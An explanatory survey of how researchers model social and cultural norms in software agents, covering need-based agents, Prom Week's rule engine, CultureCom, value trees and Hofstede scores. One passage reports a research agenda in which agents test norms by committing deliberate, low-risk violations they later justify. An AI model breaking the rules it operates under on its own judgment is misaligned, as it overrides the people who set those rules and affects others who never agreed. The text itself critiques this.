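In the models so far, an agent's weights stay the same from day to day. Kammler lets them change by giving agents needs that work like leaking water tanks. A need's urgency is how far its tank has fallen below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.8 and a level of 0.5 give an urgency of 0.3. If the tank is above the threshold, the urgency is 0. To score an action, the agent multiplies what the action adds to each need by that need's urgency, then adds up the results. The score is still a weighted sum, but a lonely guest gives more weight to company than one who went out yesterday.

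The thesis is about policies, such as a pandemic rule that restaurants may fill only half their seats. People attend to the part of a rule that affects them. The restaurant owner worries about income and the occasional guest about getting a table, while a regular who is sure of a table can ignore the rule. The program therefore stores a list of the needs that each norm harms, and an agent decides as follows:

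1. In a familiar situation, it does what it usually does.
2. If that has become impossible or less rewarding, it looks for another action with the same purpose and skips any that break a norm.
3. If a norm has changed, it checks whether the norm harms a need that is urgent at the moment. If not, it carries on as usual.
4. If the norm does harm an urgent need, the agent considers every available action that serves this need, including forbidden ones. From the score of a forbidden action it subtracts the costs of punishment and disobedience, and it also considers the chance of getting caught.

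The agent uses a filter for quick decisions and a weighted sum for difficult ones. Obeying norms is itself one of its needs. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an owner gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 by letting in too many regulars and loses 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the fine. If the owner has obeyed the rules lately, the need to comply has an urgency of 0, so disobeying adds no further loss and the net gain is 0.14. After a recent violation, the urgency might be 0.5. If disobeying takes 0.3 from the need, it adds a loss of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The total loss of 0.21 exceeds the gain, so the owner obeys. Recent obedience therefore makes a violation more likely, as it sometimes does for people.

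However, the formula is flawed because it multiplies the fine by how urgently the owner needs money *before* paying it. An owner with a comfortable bank balance therefore counts the fine as costing nothing, even if it would empty the account. Using the urgency after payment would fix this.

Kammler tested the design with 600 guests and three restaurant owners over a simulated six months, with 20 runs of each scenario. The limit on seats began after nine weeks. When the owners could only obey, all three went broke. When they had more options, the owner who cared most about regulars let too many of them in. The owner who cared most about money obeyed the limit but bought cheaper ingredients, and the third owner did both. All three stayed profitable. Some guests booked tables, and guests with sensitive taste left the restaurants with worse food for the park.

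These reactions follow from the priorities that the thesis gave each owner. It checked them against what one would plausibly expect, not against records of real restaurants. They still illustrate a problem with measuring compliance. The owner who bought cheaper ingredients never broke the rule, so a program that counts violations would give him a perfect score even though his customers got worse meals. Similarly, a guest who must finish everything on the plate can use a loophole in etiquette by taking a very small helping.

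### When two norms conflict

When following one norm means breaking another, Kammler's agents compare how well the two options serve their needs. They settle a tie by their values, which they rank by importance. An action that promotes the most important value beats one that promotes the second and third, because the values are ranked without numerical weights that could be added up. The thesis also describes a design by Păstrăv in which agents always follow a social norm over a policy that conflicts with it. This fits people who kept shaking hands throughout the pandemic, but not the many who stopped.

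If the same conflict keeps recurring, the norm itself may be the problem. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, assume that people are motivated to act for the common good internally by values and externally by norms. When the two conflict, the organisation can revise its norms or its members can reconsider their values. For example, a rule requiring vaccination may outlast the pandemic it was meant for. Repeated violations suggest that a norm no longer fits people's values, though a single violation may mean nothing. Widespread compliance doesn't prove that a norm fits, since people may simply fear the sanctions.

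Ajmeri and colleagues propose measuring such mismatches and letting agents test norms through deliberate, low-risk violations, which they would have to justify. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiment. The proposal suits a company or club, which can amend its own rules, better than it suits a national culture. Testing etiquette this way would also mean being slightly rude to people who haven't agreed to take part.

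### Whose norms apply between two cultures?

Some conflicts between cultures disappear once each norm includes a condition such as "in Japan" or "in Germany", because only the local norm then applies. If Ms Tanaka and Mr Weber are both at the door in Osaka, the robot could also bow to her and offer him its hand, provided that neither minds how it greets the other.

The hard cases are actions that affect everybody at once. For example, an assistant planning a dinner for Farid and ten German officers has to decide whether to begin with a whisky toast. If the toast scores +0.1 for each German and −0.855 for Farid, the total is +0.145 and the assistant orders the whisky. With eight Germans the total would be −0.055, so Farid's religion prevents the toast only if there are eight or fewer Germans. This is the same problem as the six courtesies, except that other people get the benefit and Farid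 gets only the offence.

The assistant could instead choose the option whose worst effect on any one guest is smallest. Farid would then be spared the toast however many Germans came. But this rule gives the most power to whoever is most offended. A guest who was deeply offended by a woman chairing the meeting would get his way too. A person has to decide which offences deserve protection, because neither rule can determine that.

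Ajmeri and colleagues treat an agent and the person or organisation it acts for as a pair. The person or organisation is accountable for what the pair does, and more so the more autonomous the agent is. By that standard, the host of the dinner is accountable for the toast even if the assistant ordered the whisky, so the assistant should ask the host before it sends out the menu.

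## Why do hand-written links become unmanageable?

A designer can write the links for one meeting in one culture by hand, but an agent that has to behave well in many places needs far more. The links also affect one another, norms change after someone has written them down, and few people know a culture well enough to say whether a link is right. Designers have mostly responded by building modular culture models, whose parts authors can reuse or replace separately.

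### Counting the links

CAB's test culture, the Shiri-Stawks, had 36 actions and 35 states, so its authors could have written 36 × 35 = 1,260 links. Solomon and colleagues wrote 68, which is about 5% of the possible links and roughly two per action. Suppose a designer now wants an assistant that knows 1,000 actions, distinguishes 20 contexts and works in 10 cultures, with the same number of norms and the same share of links filled in:

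| | CAB's test culture | Larger assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 36 | 1,000 |
| Norms | 35 | 35 |
| Contexts | 1 | 20 |
| Cultures | 1 | 10 |
| **Possible links** | 1,260 | 7,000,000 |
| **Links to write** | 68 | about 378,000 |

At half a minute per link, one person typing full time would need almost two years.

The other 6.6 million cells are empty, and CAB treats a missing link as zero, so nobody has to write them. Most are obviously safe to leave out. For example, bragging about one's home-town sports team has no bearing on anyone's observance of Islam. But some links are easy to overlook. "Give chocolates" seems unrelated to observance until a visitor brings chocolates filled with liqueur. If the designer didn't think of this, the cell is blank and looks the same as those the designer rightly chose to leave empty. Checking every blank for five seconds would take over five years,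 longer than writing the links.

Because the links are sparse, the number the designer must write need not grow with the list of norms. If the ten cultures need 100 norms between them, there are 20 million possible links, but the number to write stays at 378,000 as long as each action bears on about two norms. Each new action, context or culture, however, adds links to write.

Some links work in many contexts. In their survey of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues asked whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly consider it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. They calculated that factors other than the behaviour itself accounted for 9% of the variation in answers for vulgarity, 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. A designer could therefore write most links to a norm of decency once and reuse them in all 20 contexts. Links to a norm of consideration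 need more care, since laughing out loud bothers people in a library but not at a party.

Cultures can share links too. If the designer writes one default set of about 38,000 links and then changes a tenth of them for each of the ten cultures, the total falls from 378,000 to about 76,000. Eriksson and colleagues provide some support for this approach, because they found that the order of behaviours from least to most appropriate was similar across societies. But they studied behaviours such as eating, talking and laughing, and asked their local collaborators to report any that would not be relevant in their society. Such a list is likely to understate the differences, because it omits bows, whisky toasts and other actions whose meaning is particular to a culture. The designer also has to compare the whole default set with each culture to find out which tenth to change.

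### More situations than anyone can list

The figure of 20 contexts applies only if the designer already knows which 20 matter. A context is a combination of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Bölöni and colleagues estimate that their flower-selling scenario has about 10²⁰ possible states if each variable has ten levels. That corresponds to about 20 variables, and each further variable multiplies the total by ten. A program that examined a million states per second would need about three million years to examine them all.

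Most neighbouring states call for the same behaviour, so nobody has to make 10²⁰ separate decisions. Bölöni and colleagues group all states in which everyone has the same options. In a negotiation, for example, every state in which the parties have reached a deal would belong to one group. With this grouping, the flower sale needs only 14 progress states. But the grouping determines only what people can do next, and somebody still has to choose the constants in the functions that calculate how polite each action is.

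The usual alternative in games is a script, which Bölöni and colleagues criticise because designers have to start again for every new scenario. A script also works only if people stay close to the paths its writer foresaw. In *Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut*, McCoy, Treanor and colleagues (2014) provide evidence that people stray from these paths. They analysed records of *Prom Week*, a game about 18 students at an American high school in the week before their senior dance. The player decides which student does what to whom, to reach goals such as finding someone a date.

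In one story, 390 playthroughs began from the same situation, and players chose 25 different opening moves, an average of about 16 playthroughs per move. After the second move, an average of 2.4 playthroughs shared each path, and after the fourth, only 1.07 did. By then, a writer who scripted the students' reactions separately for each path would have been writing almost every script for a single playthrough.

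### Five thousand rules for one high school

*Prom Week* can handle this variety because its engine, Comme il Faut (French for "as it should be"), calculates what each character wants to do from a large set of rules instead of following a script of that kind. In *Comme il Faut*, Mateas presents the engine as a way to avoid writing every circumstance individually, which can quickly become unmanageable.

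The engine works with *social exchanges*, such as flirting, confiding or giving advice. In each exchange, one character tries to change something between himself and another, such as whether they are friends. This change is the exchange's *intent*. An *influence rule* consists of a condition and a weight. If the condition holds, the engine adds the weight to the character's wish to start an exchange, or to the other character's willingness to accept it.

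McCoy and colleagues give the example of Simon, who has a crush on his friend Naomi. With illustrative weights, the engine would proceed as follows:

1. Simon's crush adds 6 to his wish to ask Naomi out.
2. He recently embarrassed himself by mistaking her request for help with homework for a romantic advance, which subtracts 4.
3. He is oblivious by nature, which adds 3. The total is +5, so "ask out" goes to the top of his list.
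4. If the player selects it, the engine adds up Naomi's rules. Being his friend adds 2, but she is popular and he isn't, which subtracts 4, and the embarrassing incident subtracts another 3. The total is −5, so she turns him down.
5. Because they are friends, the engine picks a scene in which she does so kindly.

Adding up weights saves a lot of writing. The game has 34 statuses that a character can have or lack, such as popular, heartbroken or anxious, so one character could in principle have any of 2³⁴ combinations, about 17 billion. Nobody could write a table with a row for each combination, but if each rule depends on a single status, an exchange needs only 34 weights.

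The saving depends on the effects adding together. Where they don't, the author has to write a rule with several conditions, and the 34 statuses alone form 561 pairs and 5,984 triples. EIS's *Prom Week*, a blog post from the research group that made the game, describes a simple rule that makes characters more likely to be nice to their friends. It also describes a complex one that makes you jealous and more likely to be clingy when a friend has had little time for you lately and spends a lot of it with someone you aren't friends with. Other rules depend on the order of events, which CAB's triples could not express. For example, if one student is mean to Simon and a third student is then mean to the offender, Simon will be keener to befriend the third student.

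The designers wrote over 5,000 influence rules for *Prom Week*, a game set in one imaginary school in one culture. The game has 39 social exchanges, close to the 36 actions in CAB's test culture, but more than 70 times as many rules as CAB had links. Some of the difference comes from rules about what characters feel, such as a crush, which aren't norms. Much of it comes from context, since the rules refer to relationships, moods, personalities and past events.

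### Sharing rules, and losing track of them

To avoid needing even more rules, the designers grouped them into *microtheories*. A microtheory contains the rules that apply under one condition, such as "x feels superior to y", and attaches each rule to an intent. The rule affects every exchange with that intent. If feeling superior lowers the wish to make friends by 3, the designers write this once, and it applies to all the ways of starting a friendship.

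Authors attach exceptions to individual exchanges. For example, people who feel superior to someone may be especially keen to give that person advice, and advice can lead to friendship. An author can therefore give the "give advice" exchange its own rule that adds 5, which makes the total effect +2. Writing one rule for each pair of status and exchange would require 34 × 39 = 1,326 rules. If the exchanges had a dozen intents between them, 34 × 12 = 408 shared rules plus the exceptions would cover the same pairs.

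*Quantum Authoring for "Prom Week"* (2012) describes how the writers produced the game's six thousand lines of dialogue. They could use the same scene for different characters. The engine used the characters' traits and statuses to choose scenes, so the writers didn't have to mark by hand which characters each scene would suit.

Microtheories also address a second problem, which McCoy and colleagues call the "big bag of rules". Once an author can no longer keep track of all the rules, some will repeat, overlap with or contradict others, and having several authors makes this worse. Suppose one author decides that friends tease each other (+3), and another decides that teasing is mean and friends aren't mean to each other (−3). The two rules cancel out. If both authors write the first rule, friends get +6 towards teasing each other, twice what either author intended. Similarly, Farid objected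 twice to one bottle when his culture model had overlapping norms.

The number of pairs of rules that could conflict grows faster than the number of rules. CAB's 68 links form 2,278 pairs, while 5,000 rules form about 12.5 million. If an author sorted the 5,000 rules into 100 microtheories of 50 each, 122,500 pairs would lie within the same microtheory. It would then be much easier to check that each microtheory made sense.

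But rules from different microtheories still contribute to the same sum. Simon asks Naomi out because of three microtheories, about crushes, embarrassing behaviour and being oblivious. Even if each is reasonable on its own, the combined result could be wrong. For instance, a slightly larger weight for being oblivious could make Simon ask her out every day. An author would discover this only by running the game in the right situation, so the original problem of having too many situations remains.

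### Does reuse save time?

In *Efficient Cross-Cultural Models for Communicative Agents*, Sagae, Ho and Hobbs measured how long it took to write dialogues with CultureCom's reusable rules and with finite state automata. CultureCom keeps general rules, such as treating the other person with respect, in a separate file from culture-specific rules, such as the Afghan rule that asking about a man's female relatives is disrespectful.

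The developers wrote the same four dialogues with both methods. In each, an American-style visitor called John talks to a Colombian called Diego. Dialogues 3a and 3b cover one topic, with a better and a worse outcome, and 4a and 4b do the same for another topic. The table shows the minutes and seconds they spent on *communicative acts*, the things a speaker does with words, such as greeting or agreeing, and how many of these they had to create:

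| Dialogue | CultureCom: time | CultureCom: acts | Automata: time | Automata: acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 38:04 | 77 | 12:07 | 31 |
| 3b | 14:33 | 31 | 8:06 | 16 |
| 4a | 28:53 | 63 | 14:21 | 29 |
| 4b | 13:52 | 34 | 11:23 | 17 |
| **Total** | **95:22** | **205** | **45:57** | **93** |

Between 3a and 4a, CultureCom's time fell from 38 to 29 minutes while the time for the automata rose from 12 to 14, which is the advantage the developers hoped for. Over all four dialogues, however, CultureCom took about twice as long as the automata. The paper's introduction describes the time for a first simulation as comparable, but CultureCom took three times as long on this part of the work.

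Each act took just under half a minute with either method, so CultureCom was slower because it needed more acts. An automaton can treat "Okay, I'll get the papers to you by Monday" as a single act, which will hardly ever fit another conversation. CultureCom splits such a turn into separate acts, so "Okay" can be reused. Reuse had a modest effect by the second topic. Dialogue 4a is two turns shorter than 3a, and the number of new acts per turn fell from about 2.5 to 2.2.

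The two dialogues on the second topic still took 17 minutes longer with CultureCom than with the automata. Even if CultureCom had been ten minutes faster on every later topic, the authors would have needed five more topics to make up the 49 minutes they had lost. That could be worthwhile for a company that produces dozens of training scenarios, but four dialogues are too few to show whether the trend would continue. Newcomers might also take longer to learn CultureCom's rules than to draw an automaton.

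CultureCom also reproduced the planned dialogues less exactly. Its acts can have several wordings, so Diego might answer "I'm doing well" where the script had "I'm fine, thanks". This is harmless in small talk, but according to the team's notes on Afghan conversation, a speaker must use a fixed phrase of promising to commit himself, and "okay" is not enough. If an author listed both that phrase and "okay" as wordings of "agree", the program would sometimes turn a commitment into a vague reply.

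The timed dialogues were all set in Colombia, so they don't show how long it takes to add a culture. Sagae and colleagues examined that separately by counting what had to change. In one dialogue, John greets an Afghan called Aziz only once before getting down to business. This goes badly because a proper Afghan greeting has three exchanges: a general one, one about health and one about family. The developers then created Mike, who takes his manners from an American culture file, and the same directness led to a better outcome. An automaton would have needed copies of its acts in a new graph. Here the developers could keep the language files and the rest of the program, but somebody still had to write the American file.

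### Norms change after the file is finished

Modularity makes changes easier. If the Afghan greeting lost its third exchange, a CultureCom author would edit one rule, while someone using automata would have to find the greeting in every conversation. Shared files also prevent small inconsistencies, such as a character who says "Hello" in one scenario and "Helo" in another.

Noticing that a norm has changed is harder. Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings of 12 behaviours in 22 societies with ratings from twenty years earlier. On a six-point scale, crying had become more acceptable by 0.56 points on average, listening to music on headphones by 0.48 and eating by 0.28. Flirting had become less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31.

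Some of these changes would be easy to copy into a culture model. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, so a designer could raise its rating everywhere at once. Laughing out loud became less acceptable on average, but its rating rose in nine societies, so lowering it everywhere would have made those nine entries less accurate.

The list of actions goes out of date as well. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* compares current ratings with ones from fifty years earlier, but its new list includes taking selfies and working on a laptop, which nobody could have rated then. Each new action needs links to every relevant norm, and people may not yet agree on which norms are relevant.

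An update can also disturb rules that were correct before. Suppose a designer raises the weight for crying in public. A character who used to leave the room before crying may now stay and cry through a colleague's speech, because the weight for not interrupting is now too small to prevent it. The designer has to adjust that weight too, even though the norm against interrupting hasn't changed.

### Who can say whether a link is right?

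The designers of *Prom Week* didn't need to consult an expert on the game's culture because they had invented it. They based the school on films and wanted a light-hearted parody, so they could decide what counted as cool. McCoy and colleagues evaluated the game through reviews and play records. Players reached 46% of the possible goals in Simon's story, which suggests that they could work out how the characters would react. This doesn't show that real students would react the same way, but that wasn't necessary for a parody.

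A system for real encounters has to meet a higher standard. IMMERSE, an American military project to train soldiers to deal with strangers, used Comme il Faut but avoided most of this difficulty. It rewarded soldiers for noticing social cues that its designers considered universal, such as gestures and posture, and didn't try to teach the details of any one culture.

*Exploring the Design Space of Social Physics Engines in Games* (Johnson-Bey, Nelson and Mateas) compares such programs with the physics engines that make objects fall and collide in games. Programmers of physics engines work from agreed equations, so they can check whether a ball falls correctly. No such equations exist for how people treat each other, and competing theories explain the same behaviour differently. If two designers disagree about how much an embarrassing remark should harm a friendship, they have no comparable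 standard to consult.

Developers can ask people from the culture, but few of those people can write rules. Johnson-Bey and colleagues report that newcomers find it hard to learn how to write such rules, even though Ensemble, the engine that succeeded Comme il Faut, was meant as a general-purpose tool. On the CultureCom team, anthropologists interviewed experts on urban Afghanistan and Colombia and annotated the interviews, and the team turned the results into dialogues and logical formulas. An Afghan expert can easily judge whether Aziz sounds right in a dialogue, but probably can't check the formulas. A dialogue can also sound right when the rules behind it are wrong, because two wrong weights can cancel out in one conversation but not in the next.

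An expert who judged one link per minute would need about 630 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to review the 38,000 links for each culture in the larger assistant, and the result would be one person's opinion. Eriksson and colleagues collected an average of 54 ratings for each combination of behaviour, situation and society. Covering 15 behaviours and 10 situations took 25,422 participants and more than ten months of data collection. At the same rate, 1,000 actions in 20 contexts and 10 cultures would need about 10.8 million ratings from some 330,000 people. Each rating would measure an action's overall appropriateness, so the designer would still have to divide the rating among the norms involved.

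Even a survey of that size might miss the norms that matter most. To comply with local ethics reviews, collaborators in Saudi Arabia left out the questions about kissing, and those in Kuwait left out the questions about kissing and flirting. A robot working in either country would have no ratings for the behaviours that were too sensitive to ask about. The participants' average age was also 27, so their ratings may be a poor guide for a robot working in a care home.

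Modularity therefore makes it easier to write links and correct known mistakes. Discovering a culture's norms still takes as much work, and some mistakes do more damage, because an error in a shared rule affects every action and character that uses it. If CultureCom's developers had put the three-part Afghan greeting into the file for all cultures, Mike and Diego would both have expected John to ask after their families before getting to business. Test dialogues the developers had written under the same misunderstanding would have passed.

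## Can links be derived from values or cultural dimensions?

The larger assistant would need 378,000 links, so designers have looked for something more general to write than individual links. Suppose people bow to a host because they care about tradition, and cultures differ in how much they care about it. A designer could then enter a few scores for each culture, and the program would derive which actions are polite. Some researchers have tried this with values that psychologists think everyone shares, and others with scales that rank countries.

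### Ten values and a fishing village

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz argued that people everywhere hold the same ten basic values and differ in how they rank them. The ten are universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity and benevolence. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite each other. Someone who cares about tradition will probably care about conformity too, whereas universalism (concern for nature and for people in general) conflicts with power.

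A value such as universalism is too abstract for an agent to carry out directly, so *Simulations with Values* (Heidari, Jensen and Dignum) connects each value to actions through a *value tree*. The root is one of Schwartz's values, the branches are more concrete versions of it, and the leaves have actions attached. In the paper's simulated fishing village, for example, universalism branches into equality, and donating to the village council serves equality.

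Each villager gives every value an importance from 0 to 100. The circle limits the possible combinations. With the researchers' settings, neighbouring values may differ by at most 20, and opposite values must add up to between 90 and 110. A villager with universalism at 70 must therefore have power between 20 and 40.

Each value also has a leaking tank, like the needs of Kammler's agents, but here the shortfall is divided by the value's importance:

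priority = 100 × (importance − level) / importance

Suppose all four tanks that matter for donations stand at 40. The importances below are the two settings that Heidari and colleagues compared:

| Value | Concrete value | Action | Importance (priority) in village A | Importance (priority) in village B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Equality | Donate | 70 (43) | 30 (−33) |
| Tradition | Sustain the village | Donate | 50 (20) | 50 (20) |
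| Self-direction | Independence | Keep the money | 50 (20) | 50 (20) |
| Power | Wealth | Keep the money | 20 (−100) | 80 (50) |

In village A universalism has the highest priority, so the villager donates. In village B it is power, so the villager keeps the money. (The published selection formula picks the lowest priority, which would send agents to their fullest tank, but the surrounding text makes clear that this is a slip.)

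A donation then adds (100 − importance) × 0.2 to the tank, which is 6 points when universalism is at 70. Every tank loses 5 points per step, so the villager gains only 1 and soon has to do more for universalism. Important values fill slowly by design, to keep agents working at them. But if universalism were above 75, a donation would add less than the tank loses each step, and at 100 no action would add anything, so a villager who gave a value maximum importance could never satisfy it.

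The villagers also choose jobs and organise or attend social events. Over 1,000 steps, about 21 simulated years, village A filled nearly all its fishing jobs and brought in enough fish for the factory to hire many workers. In village B fewer people fished, the factory had fewer jobs, more people worked outside the village, and residents held as many commercial events as the rules allowed. The trees don't specify how fishing affects factory employment. That effect came from the simulated economy, so changing a few importances produced consequences that nobody had written as links.

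### Who writes the leaves?

Heidari and colleagues had to decide which value fishing serves, and they linked it to "unity with nature", one of the concrete values under universalism. As a result, the village that cared most about nature caught the most fish. They had expected that promoting universalism would make people less likely to harm the environment, but the published results cover only jobs, donations, events and the villagers' ages, so they don't show whether the fish stock suffered. If they had linked fishing only to wealth, the same value priorities would have pushed the villagers towards other work.

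Other leaves are just as debatable. Being unemployed counts as serving tradition, but people in a village where unemployment is shameful would disagree. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no standard way to turn Schwartz's values into concrete ones, and that researchers have done it "according to their taste". They also point out that people with the same value may disagree about what serves it. For example, one person buys an electric car to help the environment, while another takes the bus because they think the batteries do more harm than good. The designer can give these two people different parts of the tree, but then has to write both.

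Suppose tradition branches into respect for one's host, which is linked to bowing in Osaka and shaking hands in Karlsruhe. As with CAB's weights, changing the importance of each value can't turn one greeting into the other, because the two cities differ in the actions attached to the leaves. The ultimatum game avoids this problem because its actions are sums of money, so a formula can calculate how well each one serves wealth or fairness, but nobody has a formula for how respectful a bow is.

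The larger assistant needs only 100 importances, ten for each of ten cultures. But each of its 1,000 actions still needs at least one leaf, and an action whose meaning varies needs different leaves in different cultures.

Trees do have an advantage over a flat list of links because they record what an action is for. If its waist motor fails in Osaka, the robot can look for another action under "respect for one's host" and find the nod. A designer can add a new gesture in one place in the tree without checking it against every norm. The method may also be better suited to other decisions than to etiquette. Heidari and colleagues say that values play an explicit part mainly in large decisions, such as moving house or changing jobs, while goals and norms govern everyday behaviour.

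### Values as goals

A leaf is a label that stays the same whatever the action achieves. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object to designs that use values as labels, because the agent never reasons about what the value means. They propose expressing each value as a goal that depends on the context. For example, gender equality could mean equal pay and promotion for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home.

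The agent then judges outcomes by how far they meet the goal. For economic equality, Montes and colleagues suggest the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. Take four villagers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, which gives a Gini index of 0.25. The richest donates 10 to the council:

- If the council passes the coins to the poorest villager, the four have 20, 20, 30 and 30. The index falls to 0.10.
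- If the council gives them to the factory boss, who had 30, the four have 10, 20, 30 and 40 again. The index stays at 0.25.

In the fishing village, both donations would satisfy universalism equally, although the council gives part of its money to the factory. An agent that checked the index would notice the difference between the donations. It would also have a threshold for how much equality is enough, so an agent that cared little about equality would tolerate a higher index before acting.

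Montes and colleagues want agents to judge norms in the same way. An agent would work out or simulate what happens when everyone follows a norm, and compare the result with its goals. A group of agents could then vote or negotiate on which norms to adopt. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and a human still has to choose the goals. The Gini index measures inequality of income or wealth well enough, but a goal of respect would need a measure of how respected Ms Tanaka feels, and predicting that requires knowing what a bow means to her.

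Labels can be defended as easy to assign and often good enough. A label can record what people believe, which is useful for simulating their motives. A simulated villager who donates because he believes it promotes equality is realistic even if the council wastes the money, since real donors rarely check whether their donations reduce inequality. But an assistant that is supposed to promote equality needs a measure of how its actions affect equality, such as the Gini index.

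### One score for a whole culture

Geert Hofstede, who studied culture, described countries by their scores on a few *dimensions*. The best known runs from collectivism to individualism. People in individualist cultures mainly look after themselves and expect the same treatment as everyone else, while people in collectivist cultures belong to close groups and distinguish sharply between members and outsiders. On a scale from 0 to 100, Portugal scores 27 for individualism and the Netherlands 80. Another dimension, power distance, is how far people accept unequal power.

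The Social Importance Dynamics model uses such scores to adjust how agents treat each other. Mascarenhas, Prada and colleagues (2013), in *Can I ask you a favour?*, took its central idea from the sociologist Theodore Kemper, who held that people voluntarily act in someone's interest to the extent that they grant that person status. The model calls this status social importance, and it can be thought of as one person's standing with another. It has three components:

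- *Attribution rules* set a person's standing. For example, belonging to the same group raises it, and in a culture with high power distance so does being the boss.
- *Claims* state how much standing an action requires. Asking for directions requires little, and proposing marriage requires a great deal.
- *Conferrals* state how much standing an action grants to the other person. An agent chooses the one that grants the most without exceeding what it thinks the other person deserves.

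A designer can tie any of these amounts to a culture's score on a cultural dimension. *Modeling Culture in Intelligent Virtual Agents*, by Mascarenhas, Degens and colleagues, makes both the standing that outsiders lose and the standing needed to join a group's conversation proportional to the collectivism score, which is 100 minus the individualism score.

Suppose a visitor wants to sit down with two people who are talking in a bar. With illustrative numbers, everyone starts with a standing of 20. An outsider loses 0.1 for each point of collectivism and a friend gains 0.1. Sitting down requires 10, plus 0.15 for each point:

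| | Dutch score (collectivism 20) | Portuguese score (collectivism 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing required to sit down | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Standing of a stranger | 18.0 | 12.7 |
| Standing of a friend | 22.0 | 27.3 |

A friend may join either pair, but a stranger may join only the pair with the Dutch score. If a stranger sits down with the other pair anyway, he is about 8 short, and they think less of him. Suppose they deduct half the shortfall, leaving him with 8.6. Suppose also that explaining the way to his hotel grants 10 and suggesting that he ask in the street grants 5. They would have explained the way before he sat down, but now they suggest that he ask in the street.

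This is an efficient way to represent a cultural difference, because one score changes how agents treat strangers and friends and which requests they consider rude. The score also makes the effect of an action depend on the relationship, which a fixed action-norm link can't do.

The exact numbers still matter. With the ones above, a stranger may sit down at any collectivism score up to 40. Two countries with scores of 39 and 41 would get opposite verdicts, while countries with scores of 41 and 100 would get the same one. The cutoff at 40 has no basis in Hofstede's work. It follows from the 0.1 and the 0.15, which a designer has to choose.

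Agents also use claims to filter their own actions. In Mascarenhas and colleagues' work, an agent drops any action that requires more standing than the agent believes it has, and looks for another plan. Like other filters, this one has no exception for emergencies. The researchers recognise that people sometimes claim more than they are entitled to, but leave this for later work.

### Strangers at a beach bar

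*Traveller*, a training game for people aged 18 to 25, uses the model. The player searches for the lost pages of a grandfather's journal in three fictional countries, each with its own invented culture (Degens, Hofstede and colleagues, 2013). In one scene, the player arrives at a beach bar late at night, unable to find the hotel. The barman is away, and two customers are deep in conversation.

Individualist customers turn to face the player at once and greet him casually. The player has to attract the attention of collectivist customers, who frown if he asks "How are you?" because the question is too familiar coming from a stranger. Neither pair of customers knows where the hotel is. The barman does, but he withholds directions from a player who has been rude several times.

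Mascarenhas and colleagues tested this scene with 37 Dutch and 35 Portuguese participants. About half of each group met agents with the most collectivist setting, and the rest met agents with the most individualist one. They predicted that the Portuguese would think better of the collectivist agents, and worse of the individualist agents, than the Dutch did.

The first prediction held. As Mascarenhas and colleagues report, the Portuguese gave the collectivist agents higher ratings both for their general impression (p = .012) and for behaving appropriately towards the player (p = .034). The second prediction failed, since the two nationalities did not differ significantly in their ratings of the individualist agents (p = .309 and .325). Answers to an open question followed the same pattern:

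| Said the characters behaved appropriately | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivist agents | 48% | 72% |
| Individualist agents | 67% | 70% |

Participants' comments make the first result more convincing. Several Portuguese participants said the collectivist customers were quite friendly, considering that the player was a stranger. Some Dutch participants complained that the same customers were distant and could have helped more. This is the distinction between insiders and outsiders that the collectivism score was supposed to produce.

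However, each cell of the table had only about 18 people, so the gap between 48% and 72% amounts to roughly four people. The participants' nationality also significantly changed how they responded to the two cultures on only three of the questionnaire's roughly twenty ratings, and one such result would be expected by chance.

Mascarenhas and colleagues suggest that the scene gave the individualist agents too few chances to offend. They may be right, because those agents mostly offended by being friendly too soon. A few Portuguese participants found it odd that strangers invited them to sit down so quickly, but most probably took it as unexpected kindness. The model gives no reason to expect offence at an invitation, because an invitation is a conferral and an agent loses standing only for claiming too much. To test the second prediction properly, the scene would need behaviour that individualists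 accept and collectivists resent, such as a customer refusing to help his own cousin.

The study also can't show that the scores scale correctly. The agents had individualism scores of 0 and 100, rather than Portugal's 27 and the Netherlands' 80, and the designers exaggerated the differences so that players would notice them. A designer could probably have obtained similar ratings with one cold and one warm pair of customers written by hand.

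Degens and colleagues wrote a good deal by hand. The bar scene alone needed 5 attribution rules, 8 claims and 34 conferrals, and the collectivism score adjusted only some of them. The designers chose the amounts from their own reading of the theory. For another part of the game, they invented two greetings, a small bow with the hands near the hips and a deep bow with both hands above the head. A component in the game's agents translates gestures and words into their meanings in each culture, using associations that a designer has to define. The designers thus used general scores for how warmly agents treat people, and hand-written entries for what particular gestures mean.

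### Why a score can't produce a handshake

Van Lent and colleagues had already argued that such entries are unavoidable. Their example is that in Muslim cultures a woman should not start a handshake with a man. Hofstede's dimensions don't contain enough information to derive this rule. A designer could guess from a high score for masculinity, the dimension concerning gender roles, that greetings between men and women need care, but the same score would fit a rule that the woman must always offer her hand first.

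Conventions strengthen the objection. Bowing and shaking hands work equally well as long as both people do the same, so two communities with identical values and scores on every cultural dimension could still have different greetings through historical accident. Measuring their values more accurately would not show which greeting each community uses.

Van Lent and colleagues concede that general theories can still save work. They can indicate where culture-specific details are likely, such as in greetings between men and women, and which cultures might share details, so that an author can start from an existing culture file. Someone still has to check the copied entries, but with 38,000 entries, knowing where to look is valuable.

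For this use, the dimensions need to measure something real, and there is some evidence that the main one does. *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for "Individualism-Collectivism"* reports that Hofstede's individualism scores for 37 countries correlate at between .70 and .79 with four other measures, including one based on Schwartz's values. Hofstede's scores therefore share about half to three-fifths of their variation with each alternative. That is enough to distinguish strongly individualist countries from strongly collectivist ones, but not precise enough to settle whether a country belongs at 39 or 41, the difference that decided whether a stranger could sit down.

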